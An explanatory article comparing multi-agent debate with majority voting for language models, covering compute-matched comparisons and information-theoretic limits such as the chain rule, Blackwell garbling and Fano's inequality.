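# Two-agent debate and majority voting: when debate can win, and what information theory limits

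## What exactly is compared when debate is set against a vote?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a user who wants a more reliable answer can run it several times on the same question. Two families of methods do this. In a majority vote, the model answers several times without access to its other attempts, and the most frequent final answer wins. In multi-agent debate, two or more copies of the model, called agents, read each other's answers and respond to them. Both methods take more computation than a single answer. Debate is also slower, because each new message has to wait for the earlier ones, while the answers in a vote can be generated at the same time. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether debate is worth the extra computation and time.

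The oldest of these methods is judged debate, in which two agents argue and a separate judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check directly. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting over a language model's reasoning under the name "self-consistency". Sampling 40 solutions to each problem and keeping the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced revision debate, in which agents read each other's answers and rewrite their own, without a judge.

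### One model, several answers

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token, so repeated runs give similar answers. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens turn up more often, and one unusual token early on can change the rest of a solution. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a temperature of 1.0 and limited each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

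Du and colleagues give an example in which two copies of ChatGPT were asked how many gems are in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. One copy gave this answer. The other treated the number of rubies as an unknown, tried a few values, settled on 40 and answered 225. These were same-model agents, meaning they shared weights, prompt and tools and differed only in the random draws.

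Each of the two first answers is an independent sample, meaning one answer from a model that has seen only the question. The samples are independent on any given question, but their errors are correlated across a whole test, because when one copy gets a question wrong, the other often does too.

### The vote

Majority voting takes the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one. The winner doesn't need more than half the votes, so "plurality" would be more precise. Counting votes requires answers that can be compared, so Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the sample's text, normalised for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unweighted count.

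Voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. If a question has two possible answers and a single sample is right with probability 0.6, three samples contain a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If a single sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.352, so the vote does worse than one sample. This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applied to samples from one model. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can have a probability well under one half. Choi and colleagues show that a large enough vote will still almost surely find it, as long as it is the most likely answer.

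On the gems question, suppose four samples return 225, 595, 595 and 560. The vote returns 595. Nobody has checked any of the reasoning.

### Two kinds of debate

Revision debate starts from the same independent samples. Each agent then receives the question again, along with every agent's last answer, and is asked to use these answers to update its own. This can repeat for several rounds, after which a vote usually combines the final answers. In Du and colleagues' example, the agent that had answered 595 kept its answer in the second round. The agent that had answered 225 accepted that there were 140 rubies, but then subtracted 35 from the emeralds and arrived at 560. The two agents did not agree on 595 until the third round. This example illustrates how debate can correct an answer, but one example can't establish how often it does.

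Some studies end the discussion differently. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared voting with rules that stop once enough agents agree. In their voting protocols, a tie sent the agents back for another round.

Judged debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, is a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The original proposal had a human judge and used the game to train the agents. Later versions often put a language model in every role and skip the training. In the prompts printed in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model first produces a base answer. An "affirmative" agent restates that answer with reasons, a "negative" agent is told to disagree and offer its own, and a moderator chooses between them. If the base answer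 to the gems question were 225, the negative agent could point out that 175 − 35 is 140. If it were 595, the correct answer, the negative agent would still have to disagree, and the outcome would depend on whether the moderator recognized that the objection was wrong.

In both forms, everything the agents write, in order, makes up the transcript.

### Why two agents are a special case

If two samples vote between two possible answers and a fair coin settles ties, the vote is exactly as accurate as a single sample. Let p be the probability that one sample is correct. Both are correct with probability p². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the coin toss then gives the correct answer half the time. The vote is therefore correct with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p.

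A vote of two with ties broken by a coin toss amounts to picking one of the two ballots at random, so its accuracy is the average accuracy of the two. When the ballots agree, a random pick gives the agreed answer, and when they differ, the coin toss is the random pick. This holds for any number of possible answers, whether or not the ballots are independent. For questions with two possible answers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general rule that an even-sized vote with fair tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a vote with one ballot fewer. Breaking ties with a coin is a standard convention, and *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury theorems, uses it to extend results for odd-sized groups to even-sized ones.

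If a coin flip breaks ties, a vote between two answers is only as accurate as the two answers are on average. A two-agent debate that beats a vote of two has therefore only beaten a single sample, while using several times the compute. A two-agent revision debate also ends in a vote of two, so its accuracy equals the average accuracy of the two revised answers, and any gain has to come from the revision. With three or more agents, the final vote can improve accuracy even if the discussion does not.

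### Equal calls and equal tokens

A fair comparison therefore gives the vote as many model calls as the whole debate uses. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of agents N from the number of model calls n, where n = N × R for a debate of R rounds. Two agents make 2R calls over R rounds, so the natural comparison is a vote of 2R samples. In a judged debate the judge's calls count too, so one round under the prompts described above takes four calls, including the base answer.

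Here, R includes the first, independent answers as round one, but papers differ on this. Choi and colleagues start counting after those answers, so zero rounds of debate is the vote. "Three agents, two rounds" can therefore mean six calls or nine.

Early comparisons did not give debate and voting the same number of model responses. Du and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over two rounds with a majority vote over three responses. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this unfair in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and reran the debate method on GSM8K with nine responses per question. Debate scored half a point higher than a vote of three and about five points lower than a vote of nine.

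Debate can use more tokens than a vote with the same number of model calls, because debating agents also have to read each other's answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote of nine. Debate wrote only 1.06 times as much text, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens once the input was counted, and it took 1.6 times as long. A vote with the same total tokens would have had about 30 answers. Debate also uses more tokens than isolated revision, in which agents revise without seeing each other's answers. For a Qwen model on hard multiple-choice questions, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) lists 17,401 tokens per question for three rounds of debate, 6,170 for three rounds of isolated revision, and 253 for a single answer.

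The table below shows this calculation for two agents, with invented but plausible lengths of 100 tokens for the question and 300 for each answer. A ballot then uses 400 tokens. A revision uses 1,000, because the agent reads the question and two earlier answers before writing a new one. The percentages are the accuracy of each rival vote on a question with two possible answers, when one sample is right 60% of the time.

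| Rounds | Calls | Vote with equal calls | Total tokens | Vote with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exchange) | 2 | 2 ballots, 60.0% | 800 | 2 ballots, 60.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 ballots, 64.8% | 2,800 | 7 ballots, 71.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 ballots, 68.3% | 4,800 | 12 ballots, 75.3% |

To match a majority vote after one exchange, revision would have to raise the average agent's accuracy from 60% to 64.8% if both methods use the same number of calls, or to 71.0% if they use the same number of tokens. On a question where one sample is right only 40% of the time, a four-ballot vote is right 35.2% of the time, so debate would win even if the exchange changed nothing.

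Neither way of counting is correct for all purposes. Providers usually charge less for reading a token than for writing one, so a match on price would fall somewhere between the two columns. Reading other agents' messages also uses up context, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives every agent one fixed window for both reading and writing. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each message from another agent takes m and fixed overhead takes c, then an agent in a group of n has W − q − (n − 1)m − c tokens left for its own reasoning. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the lengths used above and no overhead, a voter can write 900 tokens and a member of a debating pair can write 600.

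A faulty set-up can also distort a comparison that looks matched. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts had been overflowing the models' context windows without an error message. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it.

### Measuring what a transcript reveals

The claim that information theory limits both methods uses a few standard quantities. Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after learning X.

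Mutual information, I(Z;Y), is how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If a witness reports how a fair coin landed, a perfectly reliable report carries 1 bit of information about the coin, while a report that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(Z;Y|X), measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. Suppose a second witness only repeats the first. The second report also carries 0.03 bits on its own, but it adds nothing for a listener who has heard the first.

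Yang and colleagues measure the "usable evidence" in both debates and votes as I(Z;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), where X is the question, Y the correct answer and Z the transcript. This is the information the transcript adds about the correct answer, beyond what can be inferred from the question alone.

By the data processing inequality, if W depends on Z and X and on nothing else connected with Y, then I(W;Y|X) ≤ I(Z;Y|X). For example, a clerk who was not at the coin toss cannot make the witness's report more informative by copying it out or by adding random numbers to the copy. The winner of a vote is a summary of the ballots, so it carries at most as much evidence as they do. For the same reason, the final answer of a debate carries at most as much evidence as the transcript.

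More evidence need not mean more correct answers. Two independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, together supply about 0.057 bits, twice as much as one. The best guess from both reports is still right only 60% of the time, for the same reason that a vote of two is no more accurate than a single voter. The extra evidence instead gives a better basis for confidence, because when the witnesses agree, they are right 69% of the time.

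The other caution is that entropy, in the strict sense, describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which a language model doesn't have. The wording of the gem question, for example, fixes its answer, so H(Y|X) is zero before any agent has written a word, yet a copy of ChatGPT wrongly answered 225.

### What "systematically" can mean

Whether debate can "systematically" outperform voting depends on which of several meanings the word has. The most practical is that debate answers more questions correctly on average, over a stated distribution of questions and at a matched budget. Debate can meet this standard and still do worse on many questions. If it gains four points on half of the questions and loses two on the rest, it is one point ahead overall, but it falls behind once the questions that favour it make up less than a third of the mix, so an average result holds only for the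 mix that produced it.

A much stronger claim is that debate gains on every task. A single benchmark where debate loses would refute this claim, but not the claim about averages. If the claim is applied to each question separately, it cannot hold, because nothing can improve on a vote that is already certain to be right. A workable version is that debate never does worse than the vote and sometimes does better.

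"Systematically" can also mean that debate provably wins under stated assumptions. Irving and colleagues prove a result of this type for judged debate. If both agents play optimally, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes far harder problems than the judge could decide alone. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy. It does not compare debate with a vote, and no one has shown that language models play optimally.

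Papers on revision debate often use the word in yet another sense. Choi and colleagues compare agents after an exchange with the same agents before it when they write that debate does not "systematically improve or degrade" beliefs on average. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, likewise look for changes that make agents drift systematically toward the correct answer. This drift is necessary for a two-agent debate to beat even one sample, but it may not be enough to beat a vote. A pair that improves from 60% to 63% accuracy over one exchange still loses to a four-ballot vote with 64.8% accuracy.

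## How much can any transcript reveal, and how much can one more turn add?

No matter how a group of agents works, its transcript cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than existed at the start. Yang and colleagues use this fact to derive one limit for votes and another for debates. Both limit the amount of usable evidence, measured in bits, and a further step converts them into limits on accuracy.

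### Evidence, one message at a time

Call the messages Z₁ to Zₙ, in the order in which the agents write them, and let Eᵢ stand for everything written before message i. In a vote each message ignores Eᵢ. In a debate it may depend on all of it. The per-step contribution of message i is the usable evidence it adds to what came earlier:

Δᵢ = I(Zᵢ;Y|X,Eᵢ) = H(Y|X,Eᵢ) − H(Y|X,Eᵢ,Zᵢ)

This is the uncertainty just before the message minus the uncertainty just after it. The uncertainty after one message is also the uncertainty before the next, so when the contributions are added up, everything cancels except the starting value and the final one:

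Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(Z;Y|X)

This is the chain rule of information theory. It holds however the agents write their messages, so it applies to both votes and debates.

A question with two equally likely answers starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a model's samples are right with probability 0.7, whichever answer is correct, one sample makes its answer 70% likely and leaves 0.881 bits, so it contributes about 0.119 bits. If a second sample errs independently of the first, the two agree with probability 0.58, which makes their answer 84.5% likely and leaves 0.623 bits. They disagree with probability 0.42, which returns the uncertainty to 1 bit. On average 0.781 bits remain, so the second sample contributes 0.100 bits.

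A single message can therefore leave a reader less certain than before, but Δᵢ is an average over all possible messages and is never negative. Evidence can be informative even when it usually points to the wrong answer. A model that is wrong 70% of the time on such questions also supplies 0.119 bits per call, because a reader who knew its error rate would pick the opposite answer.

Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the contributions can never add up to more than H(Y|X), the first ceiling. This is 1 bit for two equally likely answers and at most 2 bits for a question with four options. Yang and colleagues call it a finite information budget and note that the contributions must shrink towards zero as messages accumulate. With a budget of 1 bit, no more than ten messages can contribute 0.1 bits or more each. The ceiling doesn't determine how soon the contributions start to shrink, since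 a single message could use up the whole budget.

### The limit for a vote

For votes, Yang and colleagues add a limit on each ballot. Let I₁ be the evidence that one call carries on its own, which is 0.119 bits in the example. Applying the chain rule in two different orders gives an identity:

Δᵢ = I₁ − I(Zᵢ;Eᵢ|X) + I(Zᵢ;Eᵢ|X,Y)

The subtracted term is the redundancy, which measures how well the earlier ballots predict this one. The added term measures how well they predict it when the correct answer is already known. Yang and colleagues assume that the ballots are independent given the question and the correct answer. The added term is then zero, so a ballot contributes I₁ minus its redundancy. In the example, the second sample's redundancy is 0.019 bits, so it contributes 0.119 − 0.019 = 0.100 bits, as found above.

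Since redundancy is never negative, no ballot can contribute more than I₁. This gives the parallel bound:

I(Z;Y|X) ≤ the smaller of H(Y|X) and n × I₁

If the agents differ in model, prompt, sampling settings or tools, the sum of their single-call figures replaces n × I₁. In the example, eight calls give a limit of 0.950 bits. Nine would give 1.068 bits, which exceeds the 1 bit there is to know, so the limit is 1 bit from the ninth call onwards.

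The bound is loose well before that point because it doesn't account for redundancy. Nine independent samples carry about 0.64 bits, and the ninth adds only 0.04. Yang and colleagues write that their upper bounds "do not depend on n", but this is true only of H(Y|X). The sum has one term per call and grows with each call until it reaches that ceiling.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Samples from one model tend to share errors. Someone who knows the correct answer and sees one wrong ballot therefore has good reason to expect another, so the added term is not zero. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a matching formula for true-or-false questions. If a model's errors do not depend on which answer is correct, the added term measures how strongly one call's errors correlate with those of the others. The term has a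 plus sign, so correlated errors can make a set of answers more informative to a reader who knows the pattern.

The parallel bound can fail when samples are correlated. For example, when the correct answer is "yes", a model might pick "yes" or "no" with equal probability and then repeat that reply in every sample. When the correct answer is "no", it might pick at random again for each sample. A single reply then carries no evidence about the correct answer, so the parallel bound is zero for any number of replies. But two replies do carry evidence, because they always agree when the correct answer is "yes" and agree only half the time when it is "no". If the two answers are equally likely to be correct, the pair supplies 0.311 bits. The example is contrived, but it satisfies every condition of the bound except independence, which same-model agents are likely to violate.

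### The limit for a debate

In a debate the messages depend on each other by design, so there is no independence to assume. The chain rule still holds. Yang and colleagues replace I₁ with Iₘₐₓ, the largest contribution that a call could make after any possible history. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so every Δᵢ is at most Iₘₐₓ, and the sequential bound follows:

I(Z;Y|X) ≤ the smaller of H(Y|X) and n × Iₘₐₓ

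The replacement is necessary because a message can provide far more information in a conversation than on its own. Suppose one agent proposes an answer by tossing a coin, and another writes only "right" or "wrong" about the latest proposal and never makes a mistake. The proposal alone carries no evidence about the answer, and neither does the checker's output without a proposal to judge. Together they reveal the full bit, whereas adding up single-call figures would have put the limit at zero.

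Iₘₐₓ covers every possible history, including the empty one at the start of a debate. It is therefore at least as large as I₁, so the limit for a debate is never lower than the limit for a vote with the same number of calls. Iₘₐₓ also covers histories that almost never occur. If even one very unlikely exchange would make the next message decisive, Iₘₐₓ in the example is already 1 bit, and the sequential bound is no tighter than H(Y|X).

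Statisticians have long used a similar pair of bounds. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) consider an experimenter who takes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity, either following a fixed plan or choosing each measurement based on earlier results. In both cases, the total information about the quantity is at most a sum with one term per measurement. The adaptive bound also requires that earlier results influence a new one only through the choice of what to measure. A debate can break this condition because an agent that reads a wrong answer may copy it, so that the earlier message directly affects the new answer.

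Yang and colleagues conclude that a two-agent debate "inherits the same ceiling", H(Y|X), because it is one kind of sequential interaction. They add that this formalizes why debate "cannot systematically improve over voting if agents remain redundant". The shared ceiling follows from the derivation, but it may not support the claim about voting.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) derives a stricter limit for debates in which each round depends only on the round before. By the data processing inequality, the latest round, taken alone, can then carry no more information about the original evidence than the previous round did. This is consistent with the chain rule, because adding messages still can't reduce the information about that evidence in the transcript as a whole.

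Shin's condition is hard to meet. In the usual form of revision debate, every agent receives the question again in every round, so it still has any evidence the question contains, and it also keeps the facts stored in its weights. Shin classes protocols that supply the evidence again separately, as "open", and the bound does not hold for them. The result therefore covers debates in which the agents can no longer access their sources after the opening round.

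### What one set of weights can supply

H(Y|X) is the same for every model, regardless of what the model has learned. Agents that share a model face a lower ceiling. Let θ be their shared weights, and suppose they have no other source of knowledge about the answer, so they cannot search the web, run a program or get feedback from someone who knows. Each message then depends only on the question, the weights, the earlier messages and random draws unrelated to the answer. A reader with unlimited computing power who already had X and θ would learn nothing more about the answer from the messages, so I(Z;Y|X,θ) = 0.

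The chain rule gives two ways of splitting the evidence in the weights and the transcript taken together:

I(Z;Y|X) + I(θ;Y|X,Z) = I(θ;Y|X) + I(Z;Y|X,θ)

The last term is zero, and the second term on the left cannot be negative. Therefore:

I(Z;Y|X) ≤ I(θ;Y|X) ≤ H(Y|X)

No transcript can contain more evidence than the weights do. The derivation doesn't depend on which agents read which messages, so the same limit applies to a vote, a debate or one very long answer. The term I(θ;Y|X,Z) measures the evidence that is in the weights but not in the transcript.

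A model's weights are fixed numbers in a file, but we treat them as uncertain because someone questioning the model doesn't know them. A witness's memory is also fixed but unknown to the questioner, and each reply reveals a little of it. Ten interviews may bring out more than one interview would, but they cannot bring out anything the witness never saw.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a companion result for a reader who already has everything the agents share. If no agent has private evidence beyond that shared context, the transcript of any protocol adds zero bits of information about the answer, and even the best possible reader is no more accurate with it than without it. When the shared context includes the weights, this means I(Z;Y|X,θ) = 0.

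How much lower the ceiling is depends on how a model's errors are spread. For example, a model choosing between two equally likely answers might still have an overall accuracy of 0.7, but give the same answer to a given question 90% of the time. If this most common answer is correct on 75% of questions, a single sample is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and still carries 0.119 bits. If the weights contain nothing relevant beyond the most common answer, they carry 0.189 bits. The parallel bound would allow 0.237 bits from two calls, but no number of calls can provide more than 0.189. A large vote will identify the most common answer almost every time and be right on 75% of questions.

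Turkmen and colleagues describe a smoother version of this pattern. In their model, every question has a difficulty that all calls share, each call adds some noise of its own, and a call is wrong when the total falls below a threshold. A number ρ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the variation that is common to all calls. If each call is right with probability α, then even the best possible rule applied to infinitely many answers still makes errors at the rate

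Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.7, this floor is 4.9% when ρ is 0.1, 22.9% when ρ is 0.5 and 29.0% when ρ is 0.9. At the last value, infinitely many calls improve accuracy by only one percentage point over a single call.

Turkmen and colleagues meant the formula for calls to different models, but it fits repeated calls to one model equally well if its errors follow the pattern. The formula applies to answers given in parallel, whereas the ceiling set by the weights also applies to debate. The two limits can differ greatly. If voting levels off at 71%, that figure reflects the information in the answers, and the weights may hold evidence that short independent answers never bring out.

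### Two copies in one pool

A comparison in bits leaves open which source of information someone should prefer when there is a decision to make. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources by the decisions they support. One source is a garbling of another if someone who has the original could produce the copy by discarding details or adding noise, without looking at the truth again. In symbols, let σ(d|s) be the probability of seeing signal d when the truth is s. A garbling replaces d with a new signal d′ according to fixed probabilities κ(d,d′) that do not depend on s, so that

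σ′(d′|s) = Σ κ(d,d′) σ(d|s)

with the sum running over all signals d. As Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain, half of Blackwell's theorem is easy. Whoever has the original can always make the noisy copy and act on that, so the original is never worse, whatever the decision. The harder half runs the other way: if a source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

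A garbling of a signal never carries more bits than the original, but a signal with fewer bits is not necessarily a garbling of one with more. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world and a bet that pays nothing in one of them. A signal that carries 0.66 bits about the state earns 3/8 on average, while one that carries only 0.31 bits earns 1/2. Much of the first signal's information is about whether the worthless state has occurred, which doesn't help in placing the bet. Showing that one signal is a garbling of another is stronger than showing that it carries fewer bits, because a garbling can't do better than the original on accuracy or any other payoff.

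*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for votes and debates. Each agent has private information, which the paper takes to be the training data if the agent is a language model. The pool is all the agents' private information combined. A vote is a garbling of the pool, because each ballot depends only on one agent's information and on chance.

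The proof for debate goes round by round. The agents' opening opinions depend only on the pool and chance. After reading them, each agent forms a belief from its own information and those opinions, so that belief also depends only on the pool and chance. The same is true of the messages in every later round, so the debate's final answer is a garbling of the pool. In the proof, the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the conclusion holds even if they reason badly.

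Two copies of the same model have the same private information, so pooling it adds nothing to what one copy has. Zhang and colleagues remark that models with overlapping training data have less to combine, and identical weights are the extreme case. A second copy can still make a garbling less noisy, as extra ballots do.

Agents that hold different information can reveal much more together than copies of one agent can. In an example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is whether their sum is odd. If each of three agents sees a different variable, no single agent or pair has any information about the answer, but all three together can determine it. Any number of copies of one agent would still have no information about the answer, because they would all see the same variable.

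The best use of the pool is to choose the most probable answer given everything in it. Zhang and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the agents' probabilities together. The method is exact if the agents' private information is independent once the answer is known and all answers were equally likely to begin with. Copies of the same model break the independence condition completely. If there are two possible answers and a model gives one of them 70%, the products for two copies are 0.49 for that answer and 0.09 for the other. Normalizing gives the first answer 84.5%, although the pool still supports only 70%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate becomes overconfident as agents grow more dependent.

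*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the easy half of Blackwell's argument to single agents. If C is everything available to one agent and M is a set of messages produced from C, then an ideal reader of C can generate M and apply whatever rule works best on M. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

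The guarantee assumes an ideal agent, but Tran and Kiela point out that a real model may use a long context poorly. Once the agent works from a degraded version of C, the guarantee no longer applies, and well-designed messages may preserve more of what matters than the agent retains. The result of Zhang and colleagues also assumes an ideal reader, since the pool is best only for a reader who can use it perfectly. Their result places votes and debates below the pool but doesn't rank them against each other.

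### From bits to accuracy

Fano's inequality turns a limit on evidence into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a system's final answer is wrong with probability e, and the question has m possible answers. Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality by asking how much uncertainty is left for someone who sees the final answer. Whether it is right is uncertain by h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the correct answer is one of the m − 1 others, and picking it out takes at most log₂(m − 1) bits. The transcript contains everything that went into the final answer, so it leaves no more uncertainty than the final answer does:

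H(Y|X) − I(Z;Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(m − 1)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains after reading the transcript. When little evidence has come in, the left side is large, so e must be large too.

With two equally likely answers, the last term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0, and the inequality becomes h(e) ≥ 1 − I(Z;Y|X). With 0.119 bits of evidence, e must be at least 0.3, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%, which one sample already achieves. For the model with a favourite answer, the ceiling of 0.189 bits limits accuracy to 75%. A large vote approaches that limit, and no debate among copies of the model can exceed it.

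The table applies the inequality to the parallel bound in the original 0.7 example and compares the bound with the actual result from independent samples. For two calls, a coin toss breaks ties in the vote.

| Calls | Parallel bound | Highest accuracy the bound permits | Evidence in independent samples | Accuracy of their majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 bits | 70.0% | 0.119 bits | 70.0% |
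| 2 | 0.237 bits | 77.9% | 0.219 bits | 70.0% |
| 3 | 0.356 bits | 83.6% | 0.305 bits | 78.4% |
| 5 | 0.594 bits | 91.9% | 0.447 bits | 83.7% |
| 9 | 1 bit | 100% | 0.642 bits | 90.1% |

By the ninth call, the bound permits perfect accuracy, while the vote is still wrong on about one question in ten. Part of the gap comes from redundancy, which the parallel bound leaves out. The rest comes from Fano's inequality, which sets an upper limit on accuracy without guaranteeing that any method can reach it. For example, two independent samples provide 0.219 bits, which would permit 76.8% accuracy, but no method of combining them is right more than 70% of the time.

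With more possible answers, the limit on accuracy is further above chance. For four equally likely answers and half a bit of evidence, the full inequality caps accuracy at about 64.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many papers use a simpler form, e ≥ 1 − (I(Z;Y|X) + 1)/log₂ m, which permits 75% in this case. Scarlett and Cevher warn against using it for two answers, because its lower bound on the error rate is then negative.

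*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines Fano's inequality with the fact that a text cannot carry more information about the answer than its own entropy, C. If all answers are about equally likely and it takes β bits to identify the correct one, accuracy is at most (C + 1)/β. For a four-option question, β is 2 bits, and a single letter can carry that much, so the limit has no effect. It matters when there are very many possible answers and the output is very short. With about a million candidates, β is 20 bits, and an output with 9 bits of entropy could be right at most half the time.

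Wan and colleagues apply the formula to questions whose answers a model has to piece together from several passages of a long document. The document determines the answer, so β, strictly defined, is zero, and Fano's inequality permits perfect accuracy. To get a limit below that, they assume instead that β grows with the length of the document and the number of reasoning steps. β then stands for how hard the answer is to work out, which the proof of Fano's inequality does not cover.

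## Does a shared ceiling mean that debate cannot beat voting?

A transcript that reached the shared ceiling, H(Y|X), would leave no uncertainty about the answer, so an ideal reader of it would always answer correctly. The ceiling therefore doesn't determine whether debate or voting comes closer to it, although Yang and colleagues treat it as a reason why debate cannot systematically improve on a vote if the agents remain redundant.

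### One ceiling, different results

Even under the finer bounds, which have one term per call, the limit for debate is never lower than the limit for voting. But these bounds don't rank the two methods, because neither method has to come near its bound.

Transcripts can differ widely in how much information they give about the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is whether two towns lie on the same bank of a river. Each town is equally likely to be on the north or the south bank, and a model can recall the position of only one town per message. A message that places one town on the north bank contributes nothing, because the answer remains at even odds. A second message that places the other town on the south bank settles the question and contributes the full bit, though it too would have contributed nothing on its own. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" because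 the answer depends on whether the two facts differ.

If the agents take turns, the second agent can see which town the first recalled and supply the other, so the transcript always carries 1 bit and the second agent can answer correctly. If the agents work separately and each picks a town at random, they cover both towns only half the time, so their messages carry 0.5 bits on average. If the second agent reads the first message and merely repeats it, the transcript carries 0 bits. The ceiling is 1 bit in every case. A vote does worse than 0.5 bits would suggest, because each voter knows the position of only one town and has to guess the answer. The majority is right half the time, no matter how many voters take part.

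One agent with room to recall both towns would solve the question alone, with less computation than a debate. The example shows that debate can beat voting even when the two share a ceiling, but it gives no reason to prefer two agents to one longer answer.

Theorists have also reached opposite conclusions under the same ceiling. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two of their models. In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent's reply depends only on a hidden concept that stands for the question and the discussion so far. Under further conditions, debate can then do better than the initial majority vote. In Choi and colleagues' model, debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. H(Y|X) limits accuracy in both models, so it can't explain why their conclusions differ. Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether debate is the better choice in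 practice, because it compares debate with an initial vote that uses fewer calls.

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the proof that agents with identical information add zero bits "implies no inequality" between debate and voting when both use the same number of tokens. *PACE* therefore treats the claim that debate does no better than a vote as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

### What "redundant" assumes

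Yang and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the condition that agents "remain redundant". If this means that later messages add little evidence to the earlier ones, then debate has little to offer, but the condition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether later messages add anything.

Redundancy can also mean overlap between messages, which the formula for votes subtracts. Under the independence assumption, each bit of overlap reduces a ballot's contribution by one bit. In a debate, the same subtraction can give a badly wrong result. Suppose one agent proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and another quotes the proposal and correctly adds "right" or "wrong". The reply repeats the whole proposal, so the overlap is 1 bit, the maximum possible. On its own the reply carries 1 bit of evidence, so the formula for votes would put its contribution at 1 −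 1 = 0. Its real contribution is 1 bit, because the coin toss revealed nothing about the correct answer. The full identity gives the right result because it adds back the overlap that remains once the correct answer is known, which is also 1 bit here.

The best reply is that, in practice, agents may add little after the opening round. Yang and colleagues turned each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and estimated how many distinct directions a group's outputs cover. On ARC, a set of school science questions, groups with one model and one prompt scored about 1.2 in both votes and debates, where 1 would mean that all the outputs point the same way.

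That measure captures similarity of content, and much of the content comes from the question. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) compared groups of answers that one model gave to the same question. Their embeddings had similarities of 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. After they subtracted the average embedding for each question, the range was −0.68 to 0.64. Answers with nearly identical embeddings can therefore still differ in their reasoning. Greater variety also doesn't guarantee better answers. When Yang and colleagues gave debaters different personas, the ARC score rose from 1.20 to 1.35, but accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%.

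Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured how much new content agents added in a second round of debate. Three GPT-5.5 agents with different roles judged whether a text supported a claim, read each other's arguments and judged again. Ji scored each second-round argument by its distance from the content of the first round, where 0 means nothing new, and the median was 0.068. Ji takes this as a sign that the second round mostly changes how agents weigh the same evidence, but adds that a low median does not prove the arguments useless.

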